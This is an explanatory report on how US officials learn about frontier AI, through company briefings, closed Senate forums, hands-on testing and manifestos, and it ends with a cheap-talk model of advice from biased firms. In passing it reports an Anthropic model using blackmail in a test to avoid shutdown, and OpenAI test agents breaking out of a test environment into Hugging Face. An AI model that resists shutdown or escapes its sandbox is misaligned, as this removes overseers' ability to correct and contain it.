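# How US Officials Form Their Views on AI: Company Briefings, Hands-On Testing and Manifestos

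## Who decides on AI in Washington, and where their information comes from

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence. Presidents and their appointees have made most of the national decisions since 2023, through executive orders, export controls and voluntary agreements with companies. These decisions increasingly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of American companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The officials who respond to these models are mostly lawyers, financiers and political strategists. They have learned about the technology from other people or by trying it themselves.

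By June 2026, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) was calling the government's approach a "shadow AI policy", in which it intervened in one company at a time and published few standards, while Congress was stalled ahead of the midterm elections. The beliefs of a small number of people matter a great deal under this approach, because few statutes or published rules constrain how the government acts on them.

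### The offices and their powers

The president can direct agencies by executive order and can cancel a predecessor's orders immediately, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order on the day he returned to office. He can also delay an order, as Trump did in May 2026 when he backed away from an expected AI order over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which is published in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and is the closest thing to an official outline of who does what. It sets up a voluntary review in which a developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and agencies assess what the model can do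 in cyberattack and defense. The review section does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's code-breaking and signals-intelligence agency, has the most consequential job under the order. Its director decides, with the help of a classified test, which models count as "covered frontier models"; the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others only advise. The Treasury, under Scott Bessent, leads a clearinghouse through which government and industry find software flaws and distribute patches. Bessent does not oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its worries about the safety of Anthropic's models to him, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. This suggests that companies think he has influence over AI beyond his formal role.

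Three officials work closer to the president. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, coordinates the defense of government and civilian networks, and his office had a large part in drafting the June order. Michael Kratsios runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which has worked mainly on promoting AI. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, has no technical role and was seldom involved in day-to-day AI policy before 2026, but her job gives her a large say in which problems reach the president and who explains them.

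The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, administers export controls, which Lutnick used against Anthropic in June 2026. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and can recommend but not forbid. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current initials in June 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The latest name is consistent with a September 2026 order under which agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and binds no private party. Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI, and Commerce's only role in the review is to be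 consulted, through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body.

The people who decide on AI in Washington keep changing. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who served as Trump's first AI "czar", stepped back from daily work early in 2026, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, all reporting to Trump and Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026)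 adds Bessent and Vice President JD Vance. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Sacks still advises the president, as does Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most frontier models run.

Unlike these offices, Congress can write statutes and decide what agencies may spend. Committee chairs call hearings and issue subpoenas, the Senate confirms appointees, and staff do much of the reading, drafting and questioning for members. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over the committees in January 2027. To pass a law, they will still need 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) therefore predicts more investigation and friction than new law.

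### Why officials depend on outsiders

The government often knew the most about earlier strategic technologies because it had developed them. Federal laboratories led on nuclear technology and a Pentagon research agency led on the early internet, whereas private companies have dominated modern AI from the start. Egan, Michaels and Withers draw this contrast in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They report that the United States holds about 74 percent of the world's computing power and that the private sector owns almost 94 percent of that share.

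The knowledge also goes out of date. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes. GPT-5, released two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes. An official who judged GPT-5 by an accurate understanding of GPT-4 would have badly underestimated it. Egan and colleagues also conclude that early rules on AI have to rest on projections, because hard evidence arrives too late to write a rule around. Officials therefore have to choose whose projections to believe.

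Companies run their newest models internally before anyone outside can buy access. At that stage, officials see a model only if the company lets them in, and hear about an accident only if the company or the victim tells them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI's researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) in tests of an unreleased model. Because no general federal duty to report existed, Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

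Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 analysis of how Washington and Beijing might talk about AI safety, describes an "expertise-authority gap" within the government, where the people who know how to evaluate frontier models have no authority to make decisions about them, and the officials who do have that authority can't evaluate the models. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the federal government, but all its arrangements with the companies are voluntary and it has no control over a model's release. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations while agencies implemented the new order. Treasury has influence with the president but a small staff. The cyber director's office can coordinate agencies, but its focus is network defense, and frontier models raise other questions, such as whether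 they could help someone build a biological weapon.

The division is less clear than the term suggests. The NSA has its own AI specialists, and since June 2026 it has had the power to designate models, although designation leads only to a voluntary review. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological dangers in a top-secret setting since April 2024. CAISI's skill depends on regular contact with the companies, so the deepest expertise lies outside the government. Hiring from the companies is the obvious remedy, but it carries political risk. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over CAISI in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out four days later because of his time at the company.

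The gap affects how information reaches officials. A tester's finding has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reaches someone who can act on it, whereas the chief executive of a frontier company can call a Cabinet secretary. Early in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed to the review framework that the June order had called for. The administration decided not to publish the framework. One person familiar with the process told Nolan that only a handful of companies had been in the briefing room. Smaller developers and others outside the room had no chance to correct what those companies told officials.

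### Three inputs, and what else could change an official's mind

A *company briefing* is a private conversation in which the head or staff of an AI company tell officials what its models can do or what policy should be. For example, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders in the first week of June 2026, while his company was publishing a blueprint for federal law.

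*Hands-on contact* ranges from an idle chatbot question to a laboratory test, and how much an official learns depends heavily on the type of contact. Personal use is an official's own unsystematic use of an AI tool. In a staged demonstration, a presenter shows what a model can do and chooses the task and the example. An official evaluation is a planned test by a government body, with set tasks and recorded results.

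A *manifesto* is a long public text in which named authors forecast the course of AI and tell governments what to do about it. Anyone, including its critics, can read it and later compare its forecasts with events, which isn't possible with a briefing. Manifestos are not necessarily independent of the industry, since several of the best-known authors have worked at or run AI companies. Officials may also get several of these inputs at once, as when an executive gives a demonstration at a briefing and leaves an essay behind.

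An official may change position on AI for reasons other than company briefings, hands-on testing or manifestos, most obviously in response to events. The White House and six companies signed a safety accord in September 2026, after what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. An official who had become cautious by then may simply have been reacting to the news.

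Voters also influence officials' views on AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll from the 2026 midterms in which 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) doubts that AI decided most votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. But voters' actual motives affect officials' views less than what politicians believe those motives to be, and a politician who reads that exit poll has a reason to want regulation even without ever having met an AI company's chief executive.

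Donors also put pressure on officials, often in the opposite direction. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the technology columnist Casey Newton's argument that pro-AI political committees and Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars over the election cycle, got almost nothing for their money. Newton was writing about election results, which don't show whether the money got donors a hearing with people already in office.

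Party loyalty can explain a decision without any change in beliefs about AI. Trump, for example, did not need a briefing to cancel a Biden order on his first day. Competition with China is the hardest alternative explanation to separate out, because officials cite it on both sides of the debate. Trump has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage, but the same competition is also a reason to inspect a powerful model before a foreign intelligence service obtains it.

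### Reliability and influence

A source of information is reliable if it makes an official's beliefs more accurate, and influential if the decision would have been different without it. A source can easily be one without the other. A careful government test may be correct but change nothing because its results never reach anyone with authority, while a flattering demonstration may persuade a Cabinet secretary in ten minutes.

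Readers can judge how reliable a claim is by asking whether the listener or a third party could check it, who picked the example, and what the speaker stood to gain from being believed. Forecasts can be tested more directly once their dates have passed.

Influence is harder to establish, since nobody can rerun 2026 with one meeting removed. Four tests have to stand in for that experiment.

Timing can rule out an influence but cannot prove one, because in a busy month almost every decision follows some meeting. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, 2026, the date of Executive Order 14409, so the published text is very unlikely to have shaped the order, though earlier private conversations might have.

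An official's own words are also evidence, and they are most useful when they are specific and unflattering, as when someone admits that he changed his mind after a particular conversation. Statements that double as praise are of little use. After the September accord, Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which shows how an adviser wanted the accord to look.

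Several independent accounts are better than one, but two outlets quoting the same aide count as a single account. Much of what is known about the Trump White House comes from unnamed sources. When Bessent was in a dispute with Cairncross, for example, an unnamed source told Axios that Bessent was a "sober actor" whom the private sector trusts.

Last, the rival explanations have to fit less well. If events, voters, donors, party and China would all have led an official to the same decision, a briefing that pointed the same way deserves little credit. The strongest evidence comes from officials who moved against their party or donors shortly after a company briefing, a hands-on test or a manifesto, though even these cases can't establish influence with certainty.

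### The main federal decisions, October 2023 to September 2026

Most of these dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the administration's list of orders, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. A forerunner came just before these dates, in July 2023, when seven companies made the safety pledges set out in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

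- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- January 20, 2025: Trump rescinds it.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, built around private-sector innovation.
- November 24, 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research.
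- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, Executive Order 14365.
- March 2026: the White House publishes a national policy framework for AI and looks to Congress to enact it.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models.
- June 5, 2026: Trump directs the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department places export controls on Anthropic's newest models.
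- August 4, 2026: leading companies agree at the White House to an unpublished review framework.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

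## Private conversations with the heads of AI companies

A company briefing can be a phone call, a steakhouse dinner or a six-hour meeting with most of the Senate. The format affects whether anyone present can contradict the executive and whether outsiders can later find out what the executive told officials.

| Form | Who chooses the guests | Who else hears the claims | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
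| One-to-one meeting | The official, often at the executive's request | A few aides | A photograph and whatever each side tells reporters |
| Group call | The official who sets it up | The other people on the line | Usually only participants' later accounts |
| Dinner or breakfast | The host, often a member of Congress or a think tank | Other lawmakers, but rarely a critic or competitor | Attendees' recollections |
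| Closed forum | The senators who run it | The other guests, senators and staff | Guest lists, written statements and interviews |
| Closed congressional briefing | The committee or caucus | Members and some staff | Often nothing public |

Group calls mattered mostly in the response to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI had used the other four forms by September 2023.

### The first meetings, January to May 2023

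Altman began courting lawmakers within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, Vice President Kamala Harris and members of the Cabinet, according to the New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He asked for many of these meetings himself. In earlier years, lawmakers had to threaten subpoenas to get Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai to testify.

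In January 2023 Altman spoke at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, organized by the Aspen Institute, a think tank. He previewed GPT-4 and said it had better security features than earlier models. The lawmakers had no way to check this, because OpenAI did not release the model until two months later.

In March Altman met Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. He told Lieu that AI could have a devastating effect on labor and cut the working week from five days to one. This conversation is public only because Lieu described it to a newspaper. Two months later, Altman told senators in his sworn opening statement, reproduced in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), that he was very optimistic about future jobs. The Oregon television station KTVZ reported that he also acknowledged at the hearing that AI might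 "entirely automate away some jobs". His testimony was much milder than what he had told Lieu, though it didn't contradict it.

The White House held its own meeting on May 4. Harris and nine other senior officials, including the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and the chief of staff, met Altman, Pichai, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. President Biden dropped by. The White House readout (2023) lists the participants and three topics: how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate their safety, and how to protect them from attackers. It attributes no claims to the four executives. None of the companies would answer reporters' detailed questions about the outcome, according to Fox Business' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden, Harris*.

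The officials also heard fewer independent views than the guest list suggests. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the New York Times that the two companies had coordinated their messages before the meeting. An official who heard Altman and Nadella agree therefore learned little more than either one alone could have told them.

Officials and executives each shared information and applied pressure at this meeting. Officials told the executives that they had to make their products safe before releasing them. All four companies were among the seven that made safety pledges at the White House in July. Given the timing, the May meeting may have helped produce the pledges, but the administration was already working on AI policy and announced other measures on the morning of the meeting.

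### The dinner and the hearing

On May 15, Lieu and Representative Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner at the Capitol where Altman spoke to about 60 House members of both parties. No critic or competitor is known to have spoken. Altman answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT over two and a half hours, having it draft a bill naming a post office after Lieu and then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. An unnamed attendee told reporters that members were "riveted".

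The next morning Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. This time he was under oath and sat beside two witnesses who didn't share his views, so senators could see where the experts disagreed. Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability before companies developed or released them. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the field, warned that AI systems would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale.

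The senators were friendly anyway. One asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the regulator, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the New York Times that Altman was "having a conversation" while other witnesses came with talking points. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that the friendly tone showed how well private events such as the dinner had worked.

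The dinner itself is a poor explanation, because its guests were House members and the next day's questioners were senators. Altman had met some senators privately that spring, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, so West's broader point may still hold. But Blumenthal had his own reason to welcome Altman, who was asking for rules. He opened the hearing by saying that Congress had failed to act on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, heard the same testimony but was cooler, and warned against being "too laudatory" of OpenAI so soon.

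After the hearing, Altman briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks. The committee does most of its work behind closed doors. That evening he joined more than a dozen senators at a steakhouse dinner hosted by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. He had spoken to lawmakers in four settings in about 24 hours, and only the hearing had a transcript.

These contacts could last. Johnson, who had co-hosted the House dinner, became speaker that October, and on January 11, 2024 he met Altman at the Capitol. Both sides told Reuters that they had talked about the dangers of AI (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, US House Speaker Mike Johnson discuss AI's risk*, 2024). According to the Observer-Reporter, Johnson said afterwards that Congress had a role to play and that he and Altman had discussed a bipartisan approach, while Altman would not go into specifics. Little else about the meeting is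 public, which is fairly typical of one-to-one meetings, even with the second person in line to the presidency.

### The Senate's closed forums

Schumer thought that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. With Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between September 13 and December 6, 2023. The four senators closed the sessions to the press and the public. Schumer planned for the guests to talk to one another while senators and their staff "just listen", VentureBeat reported. At the first forum, only the four hosts could question the speakers, according to Axios (2023).

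Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023) lists guests and collects written statements and interviews, which makes the forums much easier to study than the dinners. The nine sessions had 165 guests. Miller counted 108 in the first six, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (in which she includes think tanks and labor unions) and 14 from universities. Judging by the affiliations she gives for the last three sessions, roughly 70 of all the guests came from industry and roughly 20 from universities.

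| Forum | Date in 2023 | Topic | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening session | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
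| 8 | December 6 | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

These totals make the forums look more balanced than they were for most senators. More than 65 senators attended the first session, where about 60 percent of the guests were prominent figures from technology companies, among them Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Civil rights leaders and other critics also took part, though *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes the guests as executives only. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the eighth session, whose guests included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The typical senator therefore heard the chief executives but missed most of the academics, though staff may have passed on what the academics said. Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, saw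 about 80 staff members taking notes.

At the eighth forum, Schumer asked each of the 17 guests to estimate, in 30 seconds or less, the probability that AGI would end in catastrophe. Several said zero, and Russell told Miller that they were almost exactly the guests with a financial interest in AI. The panel included executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, investors, academics and a labor representative, so a listener could compare each answer with the speaker's employer, which House members could not do at Altman's dinner.

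The national security session was the least balanced. Ten of its 21 guests came from technology and defense companies, their investors or a trade association, while two civil liberties groups and one union were represented. Schumer mentioned China eight times in a short opening speech and put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had also attended the first forum. According to people Miller interviewed, Schmidt and most of the industry guests called for more government money for AI. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, recalled that the companies wanted reforms that would make the Pentagon a better customer for their products. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected that the guests were discussing billions of dollars of public money, and said that spending it required strict oversight.

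Capps thought the secrecy helped, because no senator was performing for television and those who came wanted to learn. He found them well informed. Senator Cynthia Lummis had expected little of the first forum but said she learned a lot. Elizabeth Warren, who also attended, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. Senators may well ask better questions without cameras, but a false answer is less likely to be caught when only the people in the room hear it.

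The forums had less visible effect on legislation. When Schumer asked at the first one whether the government should regulate AI, every guest raised a hand. He later promised bills within months, but no comprehensive law followed. The hosts introduced one AI bill of their own around the time of the second forum, before most of the guests had spoken, so the later sessions could not have shaped its first draft. The forums seem instead to have changed how much senators and their staff knew, which is harder to trace than a bill.

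### Access to Trump in 2025

Under Trump, Altman and his rivals needed the attention of the president and his advisers more than they needed 60 votes in the Senate. The industry also met officials at large social events. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the main speech at a Washington gala whose sponsors included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. At the gala and an AI exhibition that week, Goldman (*Big AI isn't just lobbying Washington—it's joining it*, 2025) heard a lot about beating China, but nothing about copyright or a recent test in which an Anthropic model had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. An official who spent the week at these events would have heard a selective account even if every speaker had been honest.

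That September the White House invited the heads of the major technology companies and AI developers to a dinner, and Trump took several technology executives on his state visit to Britain. Amodei received neither invitation. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the company's poor access partly to its refusal to do what its competitors had done. Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta hired a former Trump security adviser. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became the largest single donor to Trump's main political committee. Amodei gave much the same explanation in an angry message to his staff in March 2026, which leaked, writing that OpenAI had donated to Trump and praised him and that Anthropic had done neither. He later apologized for the tone.

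Amodei has an obvious interest in this explanation, since it makes his company look principled. A Trump official had other reasons to leave him off a guest list. Amodei had reportedly called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, and Anthropic supported state AI laws that the administration opposed. Anthropic had also hired several of Biden's AI officials, including Ben Buchanan, who helped design the chip export rules that Trump scrapped. Even so, Amodei attended an energy event with Trump in Pennsylvania in the summer of 2025 and joined him on a trip to Japan in the fall.

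Access also didn't guarantee results. Zuckerberg wanted Trump to drop the federal antitrust case against Meta and failed to get it dropped.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia was more successful. Export controls limited which chips his company could sell to China, but in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 chip to Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. Lawmakers including Warren and Hawley had warned that such sales could erode the American lead in AI, and members of both parties criticized the announcement. Huang's is the strongest early case of a president making a decision that favored a company after talking with its executive.

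The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg Businessweek, reports that Trump and Huang appeared in public together six times between the start of the term and September 2026, including on trips to Saudi Arabia, Britain and China. Some of these appearances may have come after the chip decision. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought that Huang was "really good at speaking his language". Hammond is an informed outsider, so his opinion is weaker evidence than an account from someone in the room. The best evidence that Huang influenced the decision is that Trump sided with him against critics in Trump's own party, including Hawley, which party loyalty alone doesn't explain.

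Money might explain Trump's decision to allow the chip sales. He likes deals and was offered a quarter of the proceeds, which he could have found attractive without having any view about AI. Trade is another possibility, since Washington can offer Beijing permission to buy advanced chips in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Chinese regulators later blocked most of the sales, which suggests that Beijing did not value the offer very highly, but Trump may not have known that in December. Huang's advice could also have made the fee or the trade benefit look safe, so these explanations don't rule out his influence. The public evidence indicates that Huang had unusual access and got what he wanted, but it doesn't show that Trump would have decided otherwise without him.

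### What OpenAI asked for, in public and in private

Altman's views on regulation have changed more than once, so officials who met him in different years would have heard different advice. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools. In May 2023 he proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licenses, as the Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported. He had also called for regulation in private meetings with leaders of both parties that year, so his private and public positions on whether to regulate AI matched.

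On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee on how to stay ahead of China. He now warned against ill-considered regulation that would slow American companies down. Fortune (2025) called the testimony far different from his appearance two years earlier. The senators were mostly friendly again, though his advice was nearly the opposite. Each time, he addressed what lawmakers wanted to hear about, which was safety in 2023 and competition in 2025. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since OpenAI had grown a great deal and Chinese competition had become more serious. But a listener at either hearing could easily have mistaken his agreement with the senators for expert advice.

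By September 2026 the company had moved back and called for mandatory national safety rules. Altman also endorsed an essay in which Amodei urged developers to be cautious and to work with the government on regulation, according to The News International. Flattery is a less likely explanation for this change, because Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails at the time. The change came two months after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, so the company had seen a failure at first hand and also had a damaged reputation to repair.

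The 2023 licensing proposal later hurt the industry, because the advice that had impressed Blumenthal led some of the next administration's officials to distrust the people who gave it. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, pointed out at the time that licensing and testing could favor established companies like OpenAI. David Sacks made the argument more harshly on his podcast the same year, warning that the leading developers would push for rules only they could comply with. In July 2024, JD Vance, then a senator, worried at a hearing that premature regulation would entrench the existing technology giants. Six months later, Sacks and Vance both held power over AI policy.

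This history could not be reconstructed from lobbying filings. Federal law requires companies that lobby to report each quarter roughly how much they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted, but not what they said or which officials they met. An executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time on lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist, so Altman could have met 100 members of Congress without his name appearing on any form. The filings are more useful for finding out when a company hires outside lobbyists. For example, after its contract dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a Republican-leaning lobbying firm known for its connections to Trump's circle.

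Testimony is the fullest of these records. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 for signs of industry influence. It sorts the testimony, statement by statement, into recurring themes and records which interest each witness represented. Researchers can't do this for a private dinner, so research on how companies shape officials' views will tend to rest on the hearings, where executives know that the public is listening.

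### The people officials hear less often

Groups outside the industry also got meetings, but usually later and with less senior officials. Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July 2023, two months after she met the chief executives. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) names three officials who joined her: the science adviser, the domestic policy adviser and the head of the Gender Policy Council. It does not list the commerce secretary, the national security adviser or the chief of staff, all of whom had met the executives.

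A place at a forum didn't guarantee much speaking time either. At the fourth Insight Forum, 16 guests shared two hours. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but ran out of time. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable share of the time. Artists had one representative among the 43 guests at the first two forums, in the year that Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly over AI. Labor unions were better represented, with 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums.

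Smaller developers are a less obvious case because they also have something to sell. Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, both spoke at the second forum. They could have told senators how a licensing system would affect an organization with fewer lawyers than OpenAI. But only the first forum, with its famous guests, drew two-thirds of the Senate.

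Academics with no company to promote can sometimes get the same private audience as a chief executive. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and had left Google in 2023, gave members of Congress a closed briefing on AI. Hinton doesn't represent a developer and would gain no contract or favorable rule if members believed him. They still had to take much of what he said on trust, as Altman's listeners had in 2023, because an independent expert's claims are just as hard to check in a closed briefing. Independent experts also can't keep returning the way companies can. At the end of the same month, technology executives arrived in Washington for another round of meetings. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected officials to celebrate them more than reprimand them, despite a weekend of alarming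 news about their products.

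## How much an official can learn from a company with a stake

Nearly every executive in these meetings wanted something from the officials, such as an export permit or a lighter rule. An official can still learn from such an executive, but how much depends on how far their interests differ, whether anyone can check the executive's claims, and what the executive gives up by making them. Economists have studied these conditions since the 1970s. Their models are far simpler than real dealings in Washington, but they help explain when officials should believe a company's warning or reassurance.

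### Cheap talk

A claim is *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Altman's assurance in January 2023 that the unreleased GPT-4 had better security features was close to cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a well-informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker, who then takes an action that affects them both.

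Suppose a company knows how dangerous its new AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an official considers every value equally likely. Call the danger *θ*. The official chooses how strict policy should be, *y*, on the same scale, and wants it to match the danger. The company wants policy to be stricter than that by a fixed amount, its bias *b*. The official's payoff is −(*y* − *θ*)² and the company's is −(*y* − *θ* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

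Let *b* be 0.1. If the official believed exact numbers, a company that saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 and get the policy it wanted. The official would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would start adding 0.2, and the numbers would no longer be informative.

The company can still be believed if it gives only a range, saying "low" for a danger between 0 and 0.3 or "high" for a danger between 0.3 and 1. The official responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants a policy of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so either message suits it equally well. If the danger is lower, the policy it wants is closer to 0.15 and it prefers to say "low", and if the danger is higher, it prefers to say "high". The company therefore has no reason to lie, even though it always wants a stricter policy than the official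 does.

A dividing line at 0.5 would fail because the company would sometimes say "high" when the truth was "low". The official would respond to "low" with 0.25 and to "high" with 0.75. A company that saw a danger of 0.45 would want a response of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high". For a bias *b*, the only dividing line that works is 1/2 − 2*b*.

An official with no advice would choose 0.5 and have an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. The two messages reduce this to about 0.031. The company's expected loss is the official's expected squared error plus *b*², so the company also gains from the messages and would like to be more believable than it is.

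More precise advice requires a smaller bias. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides from Columbia University, derives the general solution, in which *N* different messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, where *b* is the company's bias.

| Company's bias | Most informative set of messages | Official's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Three: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, 0.47 to 1 | 0.016 |
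| 0.1 | Two: 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | Two: 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None that conveys anything | 0.083 |

The official learns more from "low" than from "high", because "low" covers a narrower range. If a company wants policy to be 0.1 *laxer* than the official does, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and "high" covers the narrower range. An official should therefore pay most attention when a company says the opposite of what it usually has reason to say. If Anthropic, which favors regulation, told an official that some risk was small, the official would learn more than from another of its warnings. The same would be true if Nvidia admitted a danger.

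These results describe the best case. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the adviser's messages are random and the listener ignores them. If officials have already decided that a company's warnings are marketing, the company has little reason to word them carefully.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in Washington. Officials often don't know how biased a company is, or even in which direction. A developer that wants rules to burden its rivals may use the same words as one that is sincerely afraid. Policy also has more than one dimension, and a company may want tight export controls on chips but light liability for itself. Developers also don't know exactly how dangerous their models are. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents only after it happened, so a sincere assurance from OpenAI the week before could have been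 wrong.

The official in the model also has no information of his own. A government test of the AI system would usually help him, but Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, shows that an adviser can convey less when the decision-maker has private information. A test may therefore help less than it seems to if companies become less forthcoming in response.

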